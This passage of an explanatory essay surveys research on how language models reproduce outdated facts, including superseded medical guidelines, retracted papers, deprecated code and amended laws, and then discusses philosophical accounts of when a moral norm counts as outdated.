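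Anachronisms are harder to interpret because they include people who held the post after the year in question as well as before it. For example, a model asked about 2012 might name someone who held the post from 2016 to 2019. Only the answers that are too early could result from older text outweighing later corrections.

### Detecting facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. They tested it on facts excluded from its training data, and only on questions about years after the cutoff, so that it could not succeed just by detecting a recent year in the question. Given one fact that had changed and one that had not, the probe gave the changed fact the higher score 80 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. A model can be just as confident about a former coach as about a current one,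 and methods based on the model's confidence or consistency did little better than chance, averaging 49 to 56%.

The training data can't include reports of a change that happened after the cutoff, so the probe must rely on indirect signs. It may detect how often a post gets a new holder. A simple formula based on each post's past turnover and the time since the cutoff scored 71%, while the probe scored 91% on the same questions. For posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where the formula is useless, the probe still scored 78%.

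In another check, the researchers took positions whose holder had changed between two models' cutoffs and gave both models the same questions. The older model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. This suggests that the activations reflect each model's training data, though some of the difference may come from the probes, because each model had its own, trained on labels that depended on its cutoff.

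The probe could help decide which answers to check. In a simulation, the researchers looked up the 20% of questions that each method ranked as most doubtful and kept the model's own answers to the rest:

| How the questions were chosen | Outdated facts caught |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 20% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |
| Model's uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| Past turnover of the post | 49% |
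| Probe trained to detect changed facts | 63% |

Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the changed-fact probe and 73.0% with the model's uncertainty. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer, which a real search would not always do. The probe also needs access to a model's activations, which the companies behind most leading assistants do not provide. Anyone can use public records to estimate how often a post changes hands.

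### How current the latest models are

Newer models seem to learn new facts right up to their stated cutoffs, and sometimes beyond. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. One asks on which trading day in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close. For each model, the researchers found the month in which accuracy began to fall and the month in which it reached its later, lower level:

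| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reached its low level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |

The decline can start much earlier, though. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached its low level. We would expect this if people were still writing about those months when the model's training text ended.

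Models can also be wrong about their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that xAI's Grok-4 answered questions about events up to late 2024 but gave its cutoff as November 2023. Asking a model for its cutoff is therefore a poor way to find out whether its training data could include a correction.

The financial questions are a good test of whether a model has learned recent facts, but they hardly test whether old answers outweigh new ones. For example, a question about the lowest close in August 2024 has no older answer that the model could give instead. A model could answer every such question correctly and still name someone who left office two years before its cutoff as the current minister.

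### Several causes of the same lag

An old answer can have at least three causes. The corpus may end before people have written much about the change, so the model never properly learns the new answer. The model may have learned both answers but be unable to tell which year an undated question refers to. Or it may give the old answer because that answer makes up a larger share of the text. The last two causes can act together, as with the undated question about beans.

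Thin coverage, the first cause, probably explains the decline in Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy, because there were no rival answers. It affected the last eight months. If thin coverage lasted about as long in Llama 2's corpus, it could not explain a three-year lag, but the models and questions are too different for a firm comparison.

Adding "as of year 2022" to Llama 2's questions improved its answers, which shows that a missing date can matter but not why the model favored answers from 2019 without one. A date doesn't always help. The question about Paris Saint-Germain specified 2026, yet the answer was a coach who had left before that model's cutoff. But specifying a year after the cutoff gives a model little help, because almost none of its training text was written then.

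A more decisive experiment would remove old pages from a corpus, keep every page about the successor, and retrain the model. If the model then named the successor when asked an undated question, the old answer's share of the text would have been the cause of the outdated answer. If it still didn't name the successor, even when the question gave the right year, there were probably too few pages about the successor for it to learn from. The comparison between the two versions of Pythia comes closest to this experiment, but it removed copies of the newer text instead of the older, and it measured how well the models predicted articles rather than which answers they gave.

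## Superseded science and revised safety guidance

The former ministers and coaches named on old web pages did hold their posts, but a replaced scientific finding was never true, even if researchers had good reason to believe it. If a large trial shows that a drug has no effect, the drug also had no effect when doctors were prescribing it. Safety guidance falls between these cases, because an agency's advice can be sensible given the evidence at the time and later turn out to be dangerous to follow.

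People keep citing superseded science and outdated safety guidance. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) randomly sampled 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had been cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper. Gracia had an AI model read some of the citing works, and it confirmed 24 citations. Fifteen of them relied on the retracted results, and none mentioned the retraction.

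To show that a model repeats an outdated claim because of the claim's frequency, a study has to establish that the model gives the old answer and that the old answer was more common in its training text. Researchers have mostly measured only the answers.

### Medical questions whose answers changed

Cochrane, an international organization, reviews the trials on a medical question and updates its reviews as new evidence appears. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned the abstracts of these reviews into 16,501 questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. For 512 questions the verdict had changed between versions of the review, and two annotators, one of them a physician, checked these by hand. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections called for larger trials. The 2019 version concluded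 that the drugs may reduce the risk a little, so the verdict became "supported".

Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory, with no date in any question. The researchers scored the answers twice, once against the old verdicts and once against the latest ones. For each scoring, they averaged the F1 score over the three verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when a model gives a verdict that doesn't apply or misses one that does.

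| Model | Score against old verdicts | Score against latest verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

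Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than the new ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The table only weakly supports this conclusion, because the models matched the old verdicts 32 to 41% of the time, and random guessing among the three possible verdicts would match them about 33% of the time.

Caution could explain much of the excess. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 of the questions but the latest verdict for only 160, so a model that always gave that answer would match 46% of the old verdicts and 31% of the latest ones without remembering any reviews. Averaging over the three verdicts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Many of the old verdicts also correctly described the evidence at the time, so they are closer to outdated guidance than to false findings.

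The researchers looked for a link with frequency by searching Dolma, an open corpus that they give as OLMo 2's training data, for the title of every review. The average count fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews, which have had less time to spread across the web. But title counts don't show how often the old and new answers to a question each appear. A page that names a review may endorse it, dispute it or report that its conclusion has changed, and Cochrane often keeps a title when it updates a review. OLMo 2, the only model whose corpus they searched, also scored higher against the latest verdicts, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts.

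The training text of two other models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, probably included the new verdicts, because both had extra training on biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed, a database that includes the Cochrane reviews. Both models still scored slightly higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, by 2.8 and 1.0 points. Nobody counted how many documents supported each verdict.

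On the full set of questions, five models did worse on newer reviews. Their average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Vladika and colleagues point out that the models' cutoffs could explain a drop in 2023 and 2024 but not one that began years earlier. Sparse coverage of newer reviews in the training data could explain it. Cochrane had never updated most of these reviews, so for most of the questions there was no older verdict that the models could have learned instead of the right one.

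### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for errors, but also for plagiarism, faked peer review or accidental duplicate publication, so a retracted finding isn't always false. The original text often stays available, and the retraction notice is a separate document.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of attention on social media and were retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were usually wrong.

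The models had learned something about these cases. Given the titles and abstracts of papers that journals had not retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in about 49,000 answers. All three also identified the same 14 retracted papers, while independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on fewer than one. The question may have led to an underestimate of what the models had learned. Many answers said that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, so the models may have relied on the text instead of recalling reports of the retraction.

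This failure is hard to describe as an old claim outweighing a correction, because hardly anyone writes that a particular paper has *not* been retracted. Journals retract very few papers, so "no" is a good default answer for a model that hasn't connected a paper with its retraction. Thelwall thinks news of these retractions probably appeared several times in the models' training data, but did not check any training text.

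Gracia searched one corpus, peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that forms part of Dolma. It contained about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly one in three of those searched for. In a sample of 145 retracted papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus. A model trained only on peS2o could not learn about most of these retractions, however it weighted its texts. Other training data, such as news sites, could include the missing notices for famous papers like Thelwall's 161, but is less likely to include them for obscure ones.

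*Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarizes two 2025 studies of how models handle retracted or suspect papers when nobody asks about retraction. In one, ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or suspicions. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. Neither result distinguishes retractions the models never learned about from those they learned about but failed to mention.

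### Recalling revised guidelines

Clinical guidelines make it easier to compare an old answer with a new one, because the same medical society issues both. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between successive versions of guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The models had to answer from memory.

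All 14 models chose the current recommendation more often than the outdated one. GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 54% and 27%. Among answers that picked one of the two, the outdated recommendation made up 14% to 34%, depending on the model. If old guidance dominates medical text and models match its frequency, we would expect them to choose the outdated recommendation more often than the current one.

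However, each question named the year of the newer guideline, so these were not default answers. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data could still have used the year to pick out the more recent text. Guan and colleagues tested whether models use the year by changing it to the older guideline's year, which made the outdated option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54% of its previous level. The models therefore made poor use of the year, and something else must have favoured the current recommendation. They may have learned it better, or it may have sounded more like a correct exam answer, since an AI model wrote the options and newer recommendations may read as more thorough.

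In another test, the researchers asked five models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. The right pattern is to accept the old one until the guideline changed and the new one afterwards. GPT-5 produced it in 4% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2%, and the three smaller models never did. Most answers switched back and forth with no clear pattern. When GPT-5 stuck to one recommendation for every year, it was always the new one.

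Accuracy still fell steadily for more recent guidelines, starting well before the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidance appears less often in training text. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often it appears. If they are right, thin coverage of newer guidance would explain the decline at least as much as competition from older guidance.

### Applying a revision when the new guideline is supplied

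*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) built on the same collection of guidelines to test a different ability. Its main test gives the model the evidence from the new guideline and measures whether the model can turn that evidence into a correct, complete recommendation.

They first checked which documents were really successive versions of the same guideline. GPT-5 then compared the full texts, extracted recommendations that had changed in substance, and checked each one again in a separate step. This left 1,709 revisions of 12 types, from 308 guideline updates. The researchers call the resulting test ChronoEvo. It has three conditions:

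- **Full evidence:** the model gets the topic, the old recommendation and the relevant passages of the new guideline, with the year of each.
- **Prior only:** the model gets the topic and the old recommendation, and must say what current guidance recommends.
- **Closed book:** the model gets only the topic.

GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognized the revision, was clinically correct, and applied the revision in full. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for people over 65 and now recommends it for people over 50 who have kidney disease. An answer that recommends the drug for everyone over 50 recognizes that the age has changed but leaves out the kidney disease requirement.

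| Model | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully applied it | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |

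All 14 models recognized far more revisions than they fully applied. Within a family, larger models usually did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognition and full application did not narrow by a statistically significant amount. The MedGemma result shows that medical training did not remove the gap either.

The gap partly reflects how strict the test is. An answer can leave out a detail of the revision and still be clinically correct, which explains why Sol was correct on 92% of revisions but fully applied only 78%. The prompt also asked for a direct and concise recommendation, and models were less likely to apply a revision in full when the new recommendation was long. Some omissions may therefore result from keeping the answer short. But when two surgeons assessed 300 of the answers, they judged that 144 did not fully apply the revision and that 61 of those were clinically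 incorrect.

Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B failed to fully apply 41.5% of revisions but kept superseded advice in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, its answers left something out, gave the wrong strength of recommendation or applied the recommendation to the wrong group of patients.

Old content survived most often when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%), widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%) or narrowed that group (9.2%). The rate for newly added recommendations was 3.0%. After the researchers controlled for text length, the similarity of the old and new wording, and the years between versions, these three types of revision, along with changes to medical procedures, still left more old content behind than additions did. This is partly expected, because an added recommendation has little or no old content to leave behind.

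Complete replacements had the lowest rate of full application. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of them but fully applied only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. The sample included only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the differences in full application across all 12 types could have been due to chance.

The researchers then tested a prompt, on Qwen3-4B only, that told the model to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation. Answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full application barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the margin of error. The prompt made the model drop more of the old advice but did not make it include more of the new.

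All the paper's results come from the full-evidence condition, so none of these figures measures memory. The paper gives no closed-book scores, which would have shown what models recommend when nobody supplies the guideline. The old content that remained may also have come directly from the prompt, which included the old recommendation. The recommendation's frequency in training text may have had no effect, but nobody tested this.

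### Deprecated code

Programmers use libraries, which are collections of functions that other people maintain. When the maintainers replace a function, they often mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works for now but programmers should not use it in new code. A deprecation is a dated correction, usually with a stated reason, and a program can check whether a model's code follows it.

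*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found that 25 to 38% of the relevant calls in model-generated code, across eight Python libraries, were to deprecated functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a similar figure, 37.4%, for GPT-3.5. Both results are for older models. They are also weak evidence about security, since maintainers deprecate functions to make code more readable or less repetitive as well as to fix bugs.

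Old calls may well outnumber new ones in public code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* also cites a finding by McDonnell and colleagues that developers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls. Owners have little reason to change a program that still works, and anyone who copies it adds to the old function's share. Code is therefore one of the more promising places to look for corrections that are outnumbered by older material. But the 22% figure doesn't measure how many old and new calls a model saw in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* attributes models' deprecated calls to out-of-date knowledge and to the lack of current information when they answer. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) attributes them mainly to how recent the training data is. Neither explanation distinguishes replacements that came too late to be in the training data from those that were in it but were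 outnumbered by older code.

*LibEvoBench* (2026) comes closer to separating them by comparing functions that stayed the same across several versions of a library with functions that the maintainers added, removed or changed. For most models, accuracy on the changing functions fell as the library version got newer, while accuracy on the stable ones hardly moved. The models therefore had trouble with what had changed rather than with using the library in general.

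Naming the library version in the prompt produced no measurable improvement in any model family. If the models had learned both forms of a function and defaulted to the more common one, a version number might have prompted the right form, as a date did for some of Llama 2's answers. The models may not have learned the newer forms, or they may have been unable to connect them with a version, since a line of code rarely includes the library version it was written for. Searching the training code for both forms, and for nearby version numbers, would help distinguish between these explanations.

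### Amended laws and overruled decisions

A new statute formally replaces an old one, so there is seldom any doubt about which is current. But the old one may still apply. Courts generally judge a contract by the law in force when the parties signed it, so a model that always gives the newest rule will also make mistakes.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese court cases. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021, but judges still apply those statutes to many events from before then. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to say which provisions governed the case. They scored above 70% when the Civil Code applied and below 25% when an earlier statute did. In 69 to 94% of their errors, the models cited the Civil Code where an older law governed.

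When shown the text of a provision, the models correctly identified which law it came from at least 88% of the time, so they had learned the older statutes. A reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to about 11%. Longer reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and without the reminder it lowered one Qwen model's score from 29% to 2%.

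This is the clearest case here of models favouring the newer answer. It would be strong evidence against frequency matching if the older statutes dominated the training text, and people had been writing about them for much longer. But Huang and colleagues did not count how often the old and new laws appear, and the new code may have attracted a great deal of commentary. Text written since 2021 also tends to describe the old statutes as repealed, just as later pages call a minister "former". Post-training could be responsible too, if it teaches assistants to give current law unless told otherwise.

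German law provides examples of the opposite error. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about amendments that took effect after two models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email is now enough. Without any documents to consult, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome for 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 24%. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well or better, and neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any answer. Claude declined to answer 22 questions and ChatGPT none. The models had not seen these amendments in training, so their failures don't show whether the old law was more frequent in the training data.

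Prior and colleagues also asked three newer models about older events to which an earlier version of the law applied. Without documents, the models reached the right outcome on 35 to 50% of the questions that depended on a single provision. The researchers consider their evidence for a preference for newer law mixed. The Chinese result may therefore be partly due to the size of that reform, which replaced whole statutes at once.

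The US Supreme Court sometimes overrules its own decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 examples, gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion, and asked which decisions it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them in 73% of cases and GPT-5 in 71%. GPT-5's rate was 82% for opinions since 1954 but 35% for the 17 from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues suggest the gap exists because models have read more modern legal text, but they did not measure this. Nineteenth-century opinions are also harder to follow, which may contribute.

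Like ChronoEvo, this tests reading. It shows that some models can miss a correction in the text they are given, but not whether they would present an overruled decision as good law when answering from memory. An overruled decision would be an interesting test of frequency matching, because lawyers may have cited it for decades before the court rejected it, and may still cite it to explain why it was overruled.

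### Mistakes in official texts

Gracia examined both training data and models' answers, using mistakes that the European Union had published and later corrected. The EU publishes the corrections separately and leaves the original text in place. For instance, the French version of a directive on working time required employers to keep records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two.

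The old text was more common than the corrected text in one of the datasets, EurlexResources, a collection of EU law for training legal models. Of the 2,082 passages that Gracia could test, 1,989 (95.5%) still had the mistake. An AI model judged that 46 of a random sample of 100 corrections changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Gracia also found at least 124 of 1,764 mistakes in Italian and French web text, mostly on sites other than the EU's own.

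Internet standards showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Of 2,321 verified corrections to these technical documents, 60 concerned errors that still appeared in a sample of web text. Only two of those 60 corrections appeared in pages from after the error was reported. In one error, the standard says "larger" instead of "smaller" for a setting that software uses to start a connection.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about the more serious mistakes in EU law, without supplying any documents. More than half of the 295 answers matched neither the original text nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that matched one of them, 45% matched the mistaken original. All five models said that a certain safety test for plastics in contact with food was not mandatory, as in the original text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

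Overall, though, 45% is about what a random choice between the two versions would give, and far below the 95.5% share in EurlexResources. When the models saw both versions together without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When the dates and the word "corrigendum" were added, those four chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time. They had apparently not learned which version applied, but could use the information when given it.

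A more direct check compared a legal language model, trained on data that included EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. If the uncorrected text had influenced the legal model, that model should have given the mistaken wording a higher probability than the alternative more often than the general model did. Gracia had predicted a difference of at least five percentage points. Instead, the legal model gave the mistaken wording the higher probability in 53.0% of pairs and the general model did so in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One copy of a sentence in a large legal corpus may be too little to shift a model's probabilities, even when the corpus contains no correction.

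## What makes a moral norm out of date

Nobody publishes a dated notice when a moral norm changes, as the European Union does when it corrects a directive. People who call a norm outdated may mean that an authority replaced it, that opinion changed, or that better reasons showed it to be worse than the alternative.

The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned making and selling alcohol in the US. This ban, known as Prohibition, is outdated by decree because the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in 1933. It is outdated by changed opinion if most Americans no longer think selling beer is wrong. It is outdated by better reasons if good arguments show that it was a worse rule than the one that replaced it, perhaps because it did more harm than the drinking it prevented.

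A norm can be out of date in law without being out of date in public opinion or moral argument. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting a right to abortion. The ruling changed the law immediately, but it wasn't evidence that most Americans had changed their minds or that either side had the better moral argument.

Only a change made by decree leaves a plain record. Surveys record opinion, but only on questions someone thought to ask, and hardly any date from before the 1930s. A newer moral view corrects an older one only if there are better reasons for it. The repeal of Prohibition changed the correct answer to "Is selling beer legal?" but not to "Is selling beer wrong?" Reasons can also favour the older norm. Evidence that alcohol causes cancer gives the prohibitionists some support, even if few people now agree with them.

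### A corpus closed in 1820

Suppose a developer trains a model only on text written up to 1820, and 1,000 of the documents take a side on slavery, with 900 written by people who accept it and 100 by people who attack it. These numbers are invented, but people did oppose slavery before 1820. Philadelphia Quakers led the founding of the first antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont's constitution outlawed slavery in 1777, according to The New York Review of Books.

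A model that follows the majority will defend slavery, yet many of the 900 writers may never have considered whether slavery was right. A merchant who listed slaves among a ship's cargo, for example, would count towards the majority without having offered any argument. The historian Christopher Brown, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains that opponents of the slave trade concentrated on making people face what they already knew and preferred to ignore.

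Following the newest text may not help much. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, but that same year William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign in Parliament, wrote that slavery itself should continue for a while, as the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* recounts. A model that learned from him would oppose the slave trade but tolerate slavery, although Vermont had rejected slavery thirty years earlier. Following the newest text would have worked even worse with a corpus that ended in 1600, because the newer development then was that Europeans were introducing slavery to their American colonies.

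The law was not consistent either, and people misunderstood it. Burton explains in *Debates over Slavery and Abolition* that when an English court freed a man named Somerset in 1772, much of the public wrongly concluded that slavery was now illegal in Britain. Counting what people wrote about the ruling could therefore have given the wrong answer even about whether slavery was legal.

Following the best argument is more promising but much harder. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) describes how John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, came to oppose slavery. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did it but felt uneasy, and he later discussed his doubts with other Quakers and with defenders of slavery. Many of his contemporaries did similar things without unease, and nothing about Woolman's feeling showed that it was the right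 one. Both sides appealed to Christian duty, and general principles didn't settle the dispute, because it was largely about which exceptions to them were legitimate.

A model would face the same difficulty, and it would have learned what a good argument looks like mostly from people who accepted slavery. Still, its corpus would contain reasons to discount the majority view. Enslaved people wrote very little of the text. Buchanan and Powell point out in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge the abilities and situation of its victims. By contrast, many opponents of slavery were arguing against their country's economic interest. Of the three methods, only following the best argument could reject slavery for the right reason, but the model would have to judge arguments better than most of the people who wrote its training text.

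### Reversals, fashions and opposite trends

Suppose that 40% of a country's people say they would welcome immigrants as neighbours in 1995, 65% in 2010 and 45% in 2025. Judged by majority opinion, unwelcoming attitudes were outdated in 2010 and current again in 2025. Whether the reversal was a mistake depends on its cause. Buchanan and Powell argue that concern for outsiders spreads when people are safe and prosperous, and shrinks when they believe that outsiders threaten them. The belief has the same effect when it is false, so politicians can reverse an attitude by inventing a threat. If that explains the fall after 2010, nobody has shown the welcoming attitude to be wrong. If people instead learned that they had welcomed immigrants because of false information, the later attitude might be better.

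A reversal can also have official backing. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual for teachers in Nazi Germany with instructions to teach the Golden Rule (treat others as you would want them to treat you) but restrict it to "racial comrades". The restricted rule was newer than the general one and had the government's authority, so a model that updated to the latest official norm would have adopted it.

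A new majority view may be only a fashion. Suppose that for three years most office workers in a city think it selfish to wear perfume at work, and then they lose interest. If nobody discovered whether perfume harmed anyone, neither adopting the norm nor dropping it was a correction. A model whose training text ended in the second year would present the fashion as settled morality. Waiting to see whether a norm lasts would filter out some fashions, but it can't show that a lasting norm is right, since people accepted slavery for thousands of years.

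Countries can also move in opposite directions. Suppose one legalizes assisted dying as public support grows, while its neighbour, which used to allow it, bans it as support falls. The permissive norm is then current in one country and outdated in the other, both by decree and by opinion, and a model with a single default answer will be out of date in one of them. As for reasons, one country may be mistaken, or their circumstances may differ. For example, permission may be more dangerous where poor patients cannot get good care. Kitcher also allows that two traditions could each keep improving forever without agreeing, because they weigh conflicting aims differently.

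### How reasons could show that a norm was worse

The clearest cases are norms that depend on a false factual claim. Opponents of votes for women in the United States argued that women were too delicate for politics. Kellogg (2022), in a review of Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, notes that women's large-scale entry into the workforce towards the end of the First World War undercut this argument. No theory of moral truth is needed to see that it failed. But a norm can also hide the evidence against it. As Buchanan and Powell explain, if a society denies a group education and confines its members to menial work, they have little chance to show their abilities, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they have none. Text from such a society would also seem to confirm this false belief.

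Other disputes remain even when everyone agrees on the facts, and philosophers disagree about what would count as progress in them. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, argues that moral beliefs improve when people gain a deeper understanding of concepts they already have, and that practices improve when people act on this understanding. On this view, an abolitionist who applied the idea of liberty to enslaved people was using an existing concept more fully, and a corpus from 1820 would already contain the concept needed to criticize the majority. Moody-Adams blames much of the delay in changing practices on "affected ignorance", people's refusal to recognize what they could and should already know.

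It is hard to say which understanding is deeper. Woolman and his opponents shared the concept of Christian duty, and each could accuse the other of misunderstanding it. A refusal to examine a practice can't explain every case either, since Aristotle examined slavery and concluded that some forms of it were natural. *The dynamics of moral progress* objects that Moody-Adams's account is too intellectual, and that norms change mostly because of changes in social and economic conditions and in what people are able to know. That may better explain why norms change, but it doesn't show which changes are improvements.

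Kitcher starts from moral progress and defines moral truth in terms of it. He regards ethics as a social technology, which early humans developed because they lived in groups but often failed to respond to each other's needs. He calls these failures of altruism. Progress means solving such problems better, much as transport can improve without approaching a perfect vehicle. A moral statement is true if people adopted the rule behind it as an improvement and would keep that rule through an endless series of further improvements. On this account, Woolman made progress possible by starting a conversation about whether selling people was a failure of altruism.

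However, it is unclear what problem ethics is supposed to solve. *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012) argues that Kitcher switches between remedying failures of altruism to avoid the social problems they cause and remedying them for their own sake. If the aim is to avoid conflict, a society that keeps its slaves quiet by terror may have no problem to solve. Slavery clearly fails to meet the aim of responding to everyone's needs, but a theory that starts from that aim has already assumed the moral equality that slaveholders denied.

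Kitcher's later work describes an ideal conversation in which well-informed participants represent everyone affected and try to sympathize with each other. Such a conversation would also condemn slavery, again because the slaves' perspective counts from the start. Kellogg also reports the historical objection that oppressed groups have often won by seizing power, not by conversation. But how people won a change doesn't settle whether it was an improvement. Women's suffrage could be just even if men gave in only under pressure.

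Buchanan and Powell offer a way to decide how far to trust a moral judgement. They argue that it is more reliable when people have good factual information, hear from those whom the discussion would otherwise exclude, know about alternative norms and past revisions, and guard against predictable biases. They decline to define moral progress as growing obedience to the norms people now think are valid, because earlier generations were often confident and wrong. They think there are several kinds of moral progress and treat any list of them as provisional.

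They anticipate the complaint that this gains humility "at the price of vacuity". They answer that a more definite ideal would be worse, because one close to our own society would share its blind spots, and we know too little about a very different society to be sure that it would be good. Circularity is a harder problem, because they say that people judge equality most reliably where inequality is already limited, and someone who believes in a natural hierarchy has no reason to accept that. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein (2025) similarly objects that the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who assesses progress by the process that produced a change, cannot identify particular improvements without favouring liberal values. Gibbard adds, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, that people who examine their norms can also change them for the worse.

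### Relativism and unrecognized wrongs

A relativist would say that there is nothing for these accounts to describe. On the simplest version of relativism, a society's moral code determines what is right and wrong in that society, and the move from accepting slavery to condemning it was what Kitcher calls "mere change". Conventionalists reach a similar result by treating moral rules as agreements, like driving on the left. Both views explain why two countries can disagree without either having overlooked a fact.

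If the majority's code determines what is wrong, as simple relativists believe, then reformers are always wrong at first, and Woolman was mistaken about slavery until enough people agreed with him. That is an unattractive consequence. A more careful relativist can say that a society may violate its own deeper commitments, as a republic founded on liberty does when it permits slavery. This allows some criticism from within, but it gives no grounds for criticizing a society whose code is consistently cruel. Even if this relativist is right and there are no universal moral truths, better reasoning can expose factual errors and inconsistencies, so some newer views would still be corrections.

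Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, assumes by contrast that moral truths don't depend on what a society believes. He argues that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it, by which he means a serious, large-scale wrong for which many people share responsibility. One of his arguments is inductive: almost every past society committed such wrongs, often while believing it was acting well, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right.

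His other argument is about the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident about each of 15 independent judgements, such as that our prisons or our treatment of animals are not catastrophically wrong. The probability that all 15 are right is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$$

so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong. The result depends heavily on how the possible errors are related. If all 15 judgements stand or fall together, the chance of at least one error is only 5%. If no two errors can occur together, it is 75%. Williams thinks his figure is too cautious, partly because many errors do exclude each other. A society might punish criminals far too harshly or far too leniently, but not both. On the other hand, many of our moral judgements rest on the same few principles, which pulls the figure down.

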